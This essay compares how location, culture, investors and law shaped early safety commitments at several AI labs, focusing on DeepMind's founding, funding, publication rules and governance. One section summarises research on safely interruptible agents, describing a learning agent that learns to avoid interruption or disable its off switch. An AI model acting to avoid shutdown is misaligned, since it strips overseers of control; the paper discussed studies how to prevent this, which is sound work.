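# How location and national culture shaped early safety commitments at AI labs in London, the Bay Area, Paris and China

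## How a lab's location could affect its safety commitments

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Some of their founders believed from the start that AGI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

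AI labs in different cities started with very different safety commitments, which are public or contractual promises about how a lab will limit harm from its systems. Some founders in London and San Francisco hired safety researchers early and wrote unusual rules about who could control their technology. Founders in Paris and Hangzhou did much less of either. The founders also differed in their convictions, their backers and when they started, so location alone may not explain these differences.

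| Lab | Year | City | Founders | First money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | London | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Founders Fund, the San Francisco venture firm of Peter Thiel |
| OpenAI | 2015 | San Francisco | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Donors' pledges of $1 billion |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 2019 | Beijing | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng and colleagues from Tsinghua University | Chinese venture capital |
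| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai | The Shanghai government, with Tang Xiaoou as director | Public money |
| Anthropic | 2021 | San Francisco | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | A $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Paris | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | A €105 million round led by Lightspeed, a Californian venture firm |
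| DeepSeek | 2023 | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, Liang's own hedge fund |

The last column shows that some labs got their first money from far away, which complicates any simple account of how location mattered. Californian investors funded the start of the London lab and led the Paris lab's first funding round, while an Estonian led the first round in San Francisco. China was the only place where the first money came from close to home in every case.

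### What there is to explain

Three outcomes can be compared across all seven labs: the safety team, the governance structure and the publication policy. A safety team is staff whose main work is to prevent harmful or uncontrolled behaviour in AI systems. The important facts are when a lab hired its first safety staff and what they worked on, since filtering offensive text is very different work from studying loss of control over AGI. The governance structure is the legal and organisational rules that determine who controls a lab and its technology. The publication policy is the lab's rules on which papers, code and models it releases, and when. The most clear-cut choice in that policy is whether to release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

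"More safety-minded" is too broad a label for comparing labs, because these outcomes can vary independently. A lab can publish everything yet employ nobody to study existential risk, or have an elaborate board and a small safety team. Founders have also disagreed about whether openness improves safety. Some have defended it as a check on concentrated power, while others have restricted it to keep dangerous methods from spreading.

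### How place could reach a founder's decisions

The most concrete way a lab's location could affect its safety commitments is through hiring. Founders recruit first among people they can meet, and in the 2010s very few researchers worked on the long-term safety of AI. Many of them lived near Oxford, an hour from London, or in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. A founder in London or the Bay Area could hire a local doctoral student or part-time adviser, while a founder in Hangzhou would have had to persuade someone to emigrate. If hiring mattered in this way, each lab's first safety staff should tend to have lived nearby before they joined.

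Ideas also spread through seminars, shared houses and dinners. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, had many members in Oxford, London and the Bay Area and became a large funder of AI safety. Someone who hears the case for existential risk from friends every week is more likely to build a company around it. But people also encounter these arguments through blogs and e-mail, and Jaan Tallinn took them up in Estonia. Shared ideas are therefore weaker evidence than shared staff that location had an effect.

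Investors have most influence on governance. Venture funds normally expect board seats and a path to a sale or stock market listing, so a founder who wants to limit shareholders' power has to find backers who will accept this. These backers may be easier to find in some cities than others, though the table shows that they readily invest abroad.

A country's law determines which legal forms a lab's founders can choose. An American founder can choose a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A British founder can set up a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is common among non-profits. Law can also require commitments that a lab would not have made voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies in summer 2026, reports that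 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frontier safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy stating which model capabilities would be dangerous and what the lab will do if they appear. Because a statute may have required it, a framework doesn't necessarily reflect local conviction.

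The last way location could affect a lab's safety commitments is through distance from a parent company. Managers eight time zones from headquarters may keep more say over whom they hire and what they publish, because the parent's senior executives work elsewhere. The same distance can exclude them from the parent's decisions about what to sell, so it could either strengthen or weaken their influence. The only test case is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

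### Imprinting, and what Silicon Valley teaches

The conditions in which a lab was founded could still affect it ten years later. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations take on features of the time in which they begin and keep them after the conditions have gone, which management scholars call organisational imprinting. *历史的延续*, a Chinese review of imprinting research by 王 and 谢 (2016), retells an example from Warren Boeker's work on American chip makers. In the 1950s the defence establishment was the largest buyer of semiconductors and paid high prices to encourage experiment, and most firms founded then cared a great deal about innovation. After 1960 private customers became the main buyers and firms had to compete on price, and those founded in that market put efficiency and cost control first.

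The firms Boeker studied shared a country and an industry but were founded in different decades. Founding dates also complicate any comparison of AI labs by city. DeepMind started in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously. Mistral and DeepSeek started in 2023, after ChatGPT had shown that language models could win a mass market and when rivals were already racing to serve it. Differences between the London and Paris labs may therefore reflect when they were founded rather than their locations.

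The best-known case for regional influence on technology firms is AnnaLee Saxenian's comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128, the ring road around Boston. *Regional Advantage* (Saxenian, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, examines why one region flourished while the other declined. Both had grown out of postwar military spending and university research. *Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) restates the argument with figures. The two regions had roughly equal technology employment in 1975, but by 1990 Silicon Valley firms had added some 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as Route 128 firms. Land and labour costs could not explain the difference, because both were higher in California. Tax levels hardly differed. Defence cuts came too late to be the cause, since the Massachusetts downturn began in 1984, while military contracts there were still growing.

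Saxenian's explanation was that Californian engineers changed jobs often and talked across company lines, while Boston firms made most things themselves and valued secrecy and loyalty. Two makers of engineering workstations, Apollo and Sun, illustrate the difference. Apollo, founded near Boston in 1980, hired its whole management team from one local computer company, designed its own processor and used a proprietary operating system. Sun, founded in Silicon Valley in 1982 by people in their twenties, adopted the UNIX operating system and made its specifications widely available. By most accounts Apollo had the better product, but Sun overtook it in 1987. Apollo had fallen to fourth place in the industry by the time Hewlett-Packard bought it in 1989.

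According to Stanford Law School's summary, Saxenian treated the difference in how often firms in California and Massachusetts went to court as a product of culture. A cultural explanation of publication policy would be similar, with local habit deciding how much a firm reveals. Gilson (1999) suggested that a legal difference may have come first. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or founding a rival after they leave, whereas Massachusetts did. California's rule does not seem to have come from a reasoned debate about innovation, which makes it harder to see the law as just an expression of an open culture. The rule may also have done more than Californian culture to help Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI and set up a competitor in the same city.

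There is also good evidence that firms in the same region can differ deeply from the start. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996), in *The Road Taken*, studied 100 young technology firms in the Bay Area and asked what kind of employer the founders had meant to build. Founders differed on what should attach people to the firm, how managers should control work and what they should look for in recruits. The researchers sorted the firms into four types, which they called star, factory, engineering and commitment. The founder's type predicted which personnel policies a firm adopted and when, and how soon it appointed a full-time personnel manager. The study included no firms from elsewhere, so it cannot show what the 100 firms had in common because they were in California. Personnel policy is also related to safety policy but different from it. Still, the findings make the founder's plans the default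 explanation for a lab's safety commitments, unless there is stronger evidence for the effect of location.

### National culture as an explanation

National culture here means the beliefs and habits that people raised or educated in one country share with one another more than with outsiders, and that would persist without any law or payment to support them. The second condition excludes Gilson's non-compete rule and China's rules on chatbots. Without it, every law could count as an expression of culture, and culture could be used to explain anything.

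If culture in this sense drove safety commitments, public attitudes to AI should hint at them. *The British reserve*, from the polling firm Ipsos, reports that 62% of Britons say AI products make them nervous, against an average of 50% in the firm's latest 32-country survey, and only 29% are excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Britain, Canada and Australia as more nervous and less excited than most countries. China, by contrast, is among the most excited countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, with fewer than half of respondents nervous, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

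The countries rank differently on other questions. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country listed. The share was 39% in Britain and 42% in France, and there was no figure for China. A separate survey by Ipsos and Google asked whether it was more important to advance science and medicine through AI or to protect affected industries through regulation. In France, 65% chose advances, as did 54% in Britain and 53% in the United States.

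If these numbers predicted how labs behave, the labs in London and San Francisco would be similarly cautious, the one in Paris somewhat bolder, and those in China the least worried. Americans' low trust in government might also push US labs to write their own rules. At first glance, these predictions fit the labs' early commitments fairly well.

A lab's location explains its safety commitments less well once there are several labs per country. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on existential risk, had seven experts grade companies on an American scale from 0 to 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the lowest as 0.65 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and 0.47 for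 DeepSeek. Anthropic and xAI are both American but scored two points apart, while xAI and DeepSeek were less than a fifth of a point apart. Grades also varied within China, where DeepSeek failed but Zhipu and Alibaba, under the same national law, did not. Companies from the same country can therefore differ by almost the whole range of grades awarded. However, these grades are judgements of conduct in 2026 by a panel with its own priorities, so they are weak evidence of what founders promised at the outset.

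The surveys also have problems as predictors. Ipsos began its annual series in 2022, after five of the seven labs existed. Results also depend on wording. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% did, compared with 31% in the Ipsos poll. The people who build AI are also not representative of the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, 73% of AI experts in the United States expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. Many founders did not grow up where they founded their labs; Legg is a New Zealander and Musk was born in South Africa. National opinion may still affect a lab indirectly, through voters' influence on laws, but studying that effect means examining the laws themselves.

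### Telling place from other causes

Nobody can rerun DeepMind's founding in Palo Alto, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that hold something fixed.

Labs in one city share a labour market, a legal system and much of their social world. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so the city cannot explain the differences between their safety commitments. It might explain the similarities, but these might also exist because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and brought their habits with them.

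Researchers who change cities can help show whether safety aims come from the person or the place. Jan Leike worked on safety at DeepMind in London, then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, both in San Francisco. If a researcher's aims stay the same after a move to another city, they did not come from the city. Because moving to another city usually also means changing employers, a move between employers in the same city, such as Leike's from OpenAI to Anthropic, is a useful check.

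The effect of location can also be tested when a lab comes under a distant owner but its staff stay put. If DeepMind's publication rules changed under Google while its researchers still worked in London, ownership or competition explains the change better than location does. A change soon after the sale would suggest that the owner was responsible, while one soon after a rival's product launch would suggest competition. When companies from several countries adopt the same text at once, as with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, local culture is unlikely to explain its content.

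Three weaknesses remain even with these tests. One is the selection effect, where a place seems to influence a lab only because certain founders or staff chose to be there. Hassabis kept DeepMind in London partly to stay at a distance from Silicon Valley, so any independence of mind the lab later showed may have been the reason for choosing London rather than a result of being there.

The comparison also covers very few labs. If each lab had decided by coin toss whether to set up a safety team in its first year, the two San Francisco labs would still match half the time, and all three Chinese labs would match a quarter of the time. Mistral is the only French lab in the comparison, so there is no way to tell whether its choices reflect Paris or only Mistral itself.

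Founders' explanations of their choices can also be unreliable, because they give interviews years later, when they know which choices turned out well and have a reputation to protect or a lawsuit to fight. In Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides gave conflicting accounts of what the founders had agreed in 2015. Emails, contracts and company filings from the time deserve more weight than such recollections. Where only recollections exist, any claim about why a founder chose a city or a board structure is provisional.

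## DeepMind in London: founders, investors, safety research and publication

DeepMind began in Bloomsbury, the university district of central London. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer, started a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL) in 2005. Shane Legg, who had a doctorate in the theory of machine intelligence, came a few years later to work at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit under Peter Dayan, an expert on how brains learn from reward. Hassabis and Legg met at UCL. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, had been friends with Hassabis since their schooldays. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine profile, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, dates the company's official founding to 15 November 2010 and places its first office in an attic across the road from UCL.

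UCL clearly influenced DeepMind's research. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Neuroscientists at UCL's Gatsby Unit studied the same process in brains. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg wrote that the brain's use of reinforcement learning was a good hint that the technique could form part of a working AGI. There was talk of a joint paper with Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers could learn from the brain. It is much less clear that the founders' concern about safety came from UCL.

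### Legg on superintelligence before 2010

Legg had taken up the subject in Switzerland, where he wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), at the Università della Svizzera italiana. The thesis examines AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weighs every computable account of its surroundings, favours the simpler ones and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because the calculation needs infinite computing power, but researchers can prove theorems about it to study what an extremely capable agent would do. Much of the thesis is about when such agents learn to act optimally and how closely real programs can approximate them. Legg also asks whether the wider implications of superintelligent machines deserve more study.

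After finishing the thesis, Legg won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to a Lecture List advertisement for a talk by Legg in London. The institute, a Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first organisations to warn that AGI could be dangerous by default. Legg therefore had a tie to the Bay Area's safety community before starting a company in London.

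The talk took place on Halloween 2009 at Birkbeck College, a short walk from UCL, before an audience of 50. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s very fast desktop computers would be common, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI", then the term for methods of keeping a superintelligent system safe for humanity. In the December blog post, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

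Legg also published a plan in 2009. The Singularity Institute seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system, and Legg thought that relying on one project would almost certainly fail. Legg proposed a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general safety ideas in the background until one team made significant progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. Others who wanted to build AGI were having similar arguments with the institute's supporters. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) after some of those supporters attacked Goertzel's project. Much of this debate took place on blogs, so it hardly mattered where the participants lived.

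Legg's remarks about academic life make London an even less likely source of the founders' fears. Most of the AGI researchers Legg knew kept the subject out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". The Gatsby Unit was tolerant enough that Legg could give a talk there on the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines could bring about runaway technological change. Still, UCL seems to have done more to bring together two people who already took AGI seriously than to persuade either of them that it was dangerous. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Legg did not know how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

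### Why the founders stayed

Hassabis has given several reasons for keeping DeepMind in London. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the main one as talent that American companies were overlooking. Hassabis also expected to have no competition for four or five years, and wanted to show that Britain could produce such a company. He also argued that because AI would affect the whole world, the people making it "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S."

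Suleyman had put it differently ten years earlier. Business Insider's *DeepMind cofounder* reports that at a conference in 2016 he credited part of the company's success to "being somewhat removed" from the Valley's way of doing things. He was explaining why the start-up had done well, although the remark sounds closer to a claim about culture. He went straight on to recruitment, saying that the best people can work anywhere and increasingly want to work on problems that matter.

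Neither founder mentioned safety researchers in Oxford or anything in British law. Most of Hassabis's reasons would have suited a company in any industry where good engineers were cheap and rivals were far away. The wish for a global perspective concerns how people use AI, but it need not make a lab more cautious. Hassabis came nearer to a cultural argument for caution in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. He said he preferred the scientific method to a "hacker mentality" of building first and asking questions later. He presented this preference as a scientist's habit and did not call it British, though many people would associate the hacker mentality with Silicon Valley.

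All these statements date from after DeepMind had succeeded. The considerable risk the founders took by staying in London is better evidence. Peter Thiel, their first major investor, wanted them to move to Silicon Valley, as Pulse reports from a talk by Hassabis. Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought a big technology company could hardly succeed anywhere but Silicon Valley. The founders refused to move, and he invested anyway. Their preference for London was evidently strong in 2010, even if their account of the reasons has become neater since.

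The claim about talent is also fairly well supported. Hodson, who considers early hiring perhaps DeepMind's greatest accomplishment, says many early recruits came from Europe. Britain was then in the European Union, so a researcher from Paris or Munich could take a job in London without a visa. That advantage came from law and geography, and it helped DeepMind hire AI researchers whatever they thought about existential risk.

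### Money from California and Estonia

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine superintelligence. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was a pretext for meeting Thiel, who funded the event. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) describes how Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house and used a point about chess to catch his interest. DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. By the time of the sale to Google, Thiel's fund held more shares than the three founders together. According to Pulse, the fund would have received about $164 million of the reported $600 million price.

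Thiel is an unlikely source of DeepMind's caution. At the 2009 summit, he said his greatest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to escape economic decline. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel liked the company in 2010 partly because backing it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found it too expensive and too mainstream. Given these views, he might have tolerated a founder's worries about extinction, but he had no obvious reason to encourage them.

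Even so, Thiel's investment is evidence against a purely London explanation. In 2010 few investors anywhere would fund a company whose stated aim was AGI, and Hassabis looked for one at a conference in California. The lab could stay in Bloomsbury because Thiel, who was based in San Francisco, agreed to fund it.

Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind because he thought AI was dangerous. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) traces his concern to March 2009, when he spent four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post from a conference in Copenhagen, reports that Tallinn told the audience that superior AIs would wipe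 out humanity and that more people should think about the risk.

"I want to displace money that doesn't care," Tallinn told Semafor about this strategy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* describes a second purpose, which was to get a seat at the table in organisations that might take too much risk. Tallinn got a seat on DeepMind's board. But Tallinn's fund did not invest in the first round, as Tallinn pointed out in a comment on the sentence *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. The fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

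With a 1% stake, Tallinn could not outvote anybody, so any influence Tallinn had must have come through argument in the boardroom. Tallinn has since judged the whole strategy a failure, because people at the labs worried in private but avoided public steps to address the problem. There is little sign of London's influence here either, since Tallinn is an Estonian who took up an idea in California and brought it to a British company's board. Some of the money then helped to build English research on the subject. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists Tallinn as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which opened after DeepMind.

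### The first safety research

Legg had worried about AGI since before DeepMind existed, but a distinct group for technical safety research formed only around 2016, under his leadership. Google had bought DeepMind two years earlier, and the founders had written ethics and safety terms into the sale.

The delay fits what Legg had said earlier. The 2009 plan was to keep safety work in the background until an AGI design began to show results, and in the 2011 interview Legg called abstract analysis "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. By 2016 DeepMind had programs that learned Atari games and beat professional Go players, so researchers had concrete systems to study. Google's money also made it easier to pay for research with no product in view. *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, had helped make the subject more respectable. DeepMind was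 based in London throughout, so its location cannot explain why the team appeared when it did.

The group's best-known early result was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre for research on existential risk that Bostrom directed. They asked how an operator could keep stopping a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped.

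"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that earns a reward for sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger one for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outdoors and carries it back in. The robot therefore earns less from working outside and may learn to stay indoors, although nobody meant to change its task. A more capable machine might learn to disable the off switch.

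Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. With enough experience, the agent's own choices should approach those that would be best if it were never interrupted again. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns, as two standard methods show. Both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and revise it after each step, when the agent has received a reward *r* and reached a new situation *s*′.

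- Q-learning moves the estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where γ is a discount on later rewards and the maximum runs over every action available in the new situation. The action an operator then forces on the program does not enter the formula.
- Sarsa moves the estimate towards *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the program actually takes next. If an operator forces a bad action, the estimate falls, and the program learns to avoid situations where interruptions happen.

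Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible under standard conditions. Sarsa needs a small change, so that its update uses the action the program would have chosen for itself. They also showed how to make an idealised AIXI-type agent safely interruptible, provided its environment is deterministic and computable. The operator's interruptions can become almost perfectly reliable over time, as long as their reliability increases slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

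These proofs concern learning in the limit and assume an agent that can explore indefinitely. A real machine may not be able to do that if one mistake can destroy it or hurt somebody. The work still addressed loss of control over a capable agent, the danger Legg had been discussing since 2009. In 2017 Leike, Orseau, Legg and colleagues made safe interruptibility one of eight problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated test environments. The paper found that two modern learning programs could not solve the set satisfactorily. The same year, DeepMind researchers worked with OpenAI on training from human feedback.

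Hiring from nearby Oxford explains little about DeepMind's early safety team. Of three early members, only Jan Leike came by way of Oxford, where he spent a short time at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind in 2016. He had come to Oxford from a doctorate in Australia under Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Orseau had previously been an academic in Paris, and Victoria Krakovna came from Harvard.

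A shared research tradition connects several of these researchers better than a city does. Legg's thesis was about AIXI, and Leike and Orseau had both worked on the theory. Armstrong used AIXI in *General Purpose Intelligence* as an example of a superintelligent agent that could have almost any goal. Oxford was a convenient place for some of them to meet and work together, but Legg had belonged to this small international circle since his time in Switzerland and would probably have recruited from it even if DeepMind had been in another city.

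### Publication from 2013 to 2025

DeepMind built its reputation by publishing papers. Its researchers described the Atari program in 2013 and published a fuller account in the journal *Nature* in 2015. In 2016 they published a paper in the same journal on AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players. Hassabis (2019), in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, counted hundreds of papers a year and mentioned open-source projects and a dedicated blog for safety research.

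The founders' academic background helps to explain DeepMind's openness. Hassabis thought of the work as science, and researchers who had left universities wanted to keep publishing. But Google's and Facebook's AI labs in California were publishing freely in the same years, so openness was a habit of the whole field, not specific to London. Publishing also brought favourable publicity, which Hodson describes as one of DeepMind's means of keeping its independence from Google at a time when the lab was making heavy losses (£282 million in 2017). A result in *Nature* could win over recruits and the parent company's executives.

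Hassabis had also never treated openness as a condition of safety. Mallaby writes, according to the *Book review*, that Hassabis imagined a group of elite scientists finishing safe superintelligence together in a secluded research centre. He modelled this partly on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. With that plan, he could publish for years and still expect to stop as AGI came closer.

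Some researchers were already complaining in 2019, telling Hodson that they needed several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a conference or journal. DeepMind believed it had to be careful not to frighten the public with the prospect of AGI. The most likely explanation for the approvals is concern for DeepMind's reputation and its parent's, combined with the founders' belief that their subject was unusually alarming. A race to sell chatbots cannot have been the cause, because ChatGPT was still three years away. Academic custom does not explain the approvals either, since university researchers rarely need an employer's permission to submit a paper.

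The rules that became public in April 2025 had a more commercial purpose. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) adds that DeepMind held back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. Work that could expose weaknesses in a product or give away a valuable technique became especially hard to publish. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

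The timing suggests that competition, more than Google's ownership, led DeepMind to tighten its publication rules. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and five years later the lab was still publishing hundreds of papers annually. The stricter rules came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and Google decided in 2023 to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI lab. Ownership still mattered, because it gave DeepMind a commercial product to defend. The merger weakens this before-and-after comparison, because it brought in many researchers who had never worked in London.

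DeepMind continued to share its science most openly where doing so gave little away to rival chatbot makers. Hassabis and Manyika cite a *Nature* paper on a system that solves olympiad mathematics problems, published in November 2025, seven months after the reports of an embargo. They also describe how DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put predicted structures for 200 million proteins into a free database.

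### Hiring after the race began

If open publication was a large part of DeepMind's appeal, tighter publication rules should have made hiring harder. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, that seem consistent with this. DeepMind made 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, the lab hired about twelve such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Anthropic's ratio was 22 to one and OpenAI's was 5.7 to one. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic.

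Zeki compiled these numbers in August 2026 from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar technical staff, and left out managers, executives and interns. It may have missed people about whom little information is public. DeepMind's research and engineering staff still grew by about 27% a year, and its falling share of hires does not mean that it hired fewer people, since its rivals were expanding from a much smaller base.

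Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but it also coincided with several other changes. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, falling morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini, Google's family of AI models. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." The figures don't show how much of the decline was due to the embargo rather than the pay or the change of work, and all three followed from the same commercial race.

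The figures also bear on Hassabis's original case for London. A lab with no local competitors for four or five years could hire overlooked researchers without outbidding anyone, and it lost that advantage once other companies started recruiting there. Anthropic and Mistral gained most from DeepMind's falling share in the region. But Zeki's regional figures cover hiring across three continents, so they are weak evidence of whether researchers are leaving London itself. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind in 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London.

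## DeepMind's attempt to govern itself apart from Google

DeepMind's founders had room to bargain when Google offered to buy the company. Hodson writes that they still had plenty of cash and had sketched out a plan to fund their research by designing games. Hassabis negotiated for much of 2013, and the sale in January 2014 included conditions that founders seldom ask of a buyer.

Google promised not to use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. Senior barristers in London also drew up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever built it, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

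Neither company has published the agreement, and DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about it. As Hodson's source describes the agreement, the board's powers concerned AGI, so they did not clearly cover anything Google built or sold before AGI existed, and the two companies could later disagree about whether a particular system qualified. The promise about weapons was more immediate, but outsiders cannot tell how long it was meant to last or who could enforce it.

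The founders' convictions shaped these terms more than their location did. London lawyers drafted them, but only people who expected to build AGI would have asked for a clause about who controls it. A 2014 magazine profile, quoted by 9to5Google, took the planned ethics board as a strong sign that Hassabis expected rapid progress.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met only once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company near Los Angeles. Musk was an early investor in DeepMind and shared its founders' fear of AGI, which made him an obvious adviser. But he also disliked the idea of Google controlling the technology, and by December he had helped found OpenAI as a rival, so DeepMind could hardly keep showing him its plans.

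Replacing Musk would not have solved the problem, because in 2015 few outsiders took AGI seriously enough to be useful on such a board, and those who did often wanted a say in how it was built. People with no stake in the outcome would have been easier to trust but would probably have known much less. The board continued to exist formally, and in 2019 a source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. The companies never published the full membership.

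### Project Mario

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This meant DeepMind might become a separate company too, and its founders began a long negotiation known as Project Mario. The drafts are not public, and most of what outsiders know comes from books and press reports that rely on participants' memories, so the reported sums and dates may be inexact.

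An early plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the two companies disagreed, the independents would have decided the vote, because either side would have needed two of them for a majority. The plan would have given outsiders more power than the ethics board had, because they would have voted on how the company was run and not only on AGI. It also made the choice of independents crucial, and the SpaceX meeting had already shown how hard such people were to find.

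The founders then wanted to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, whose constitution can commit it to a public purpose. Such a company has no shareholders, so nobody could have taken control by buying shares. This is the clearest case of British law shaping the founders' plans, though the law affected the legal form they wanted, not their aim. An American lab could get much the same protection from a non-profit corporation, as OpenAI did in 2015.

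A company without shares cannot sell any to investors or use them to pay staff, so DeepMind needed another source of money. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's history of the company, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree to the separation.

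Hoffman's pledge was too small to fund DeepMind for long. It would have covered less than three years of losses at the 2017 rate of about $360 million a year, assuming that costs stopped growing and that Alphabet kept buying DeepMind's services, for which it paid £54 million that year. The pledge was probably more useful as a bargaining tool, because the founders could tell Google they had somewhere else to go.

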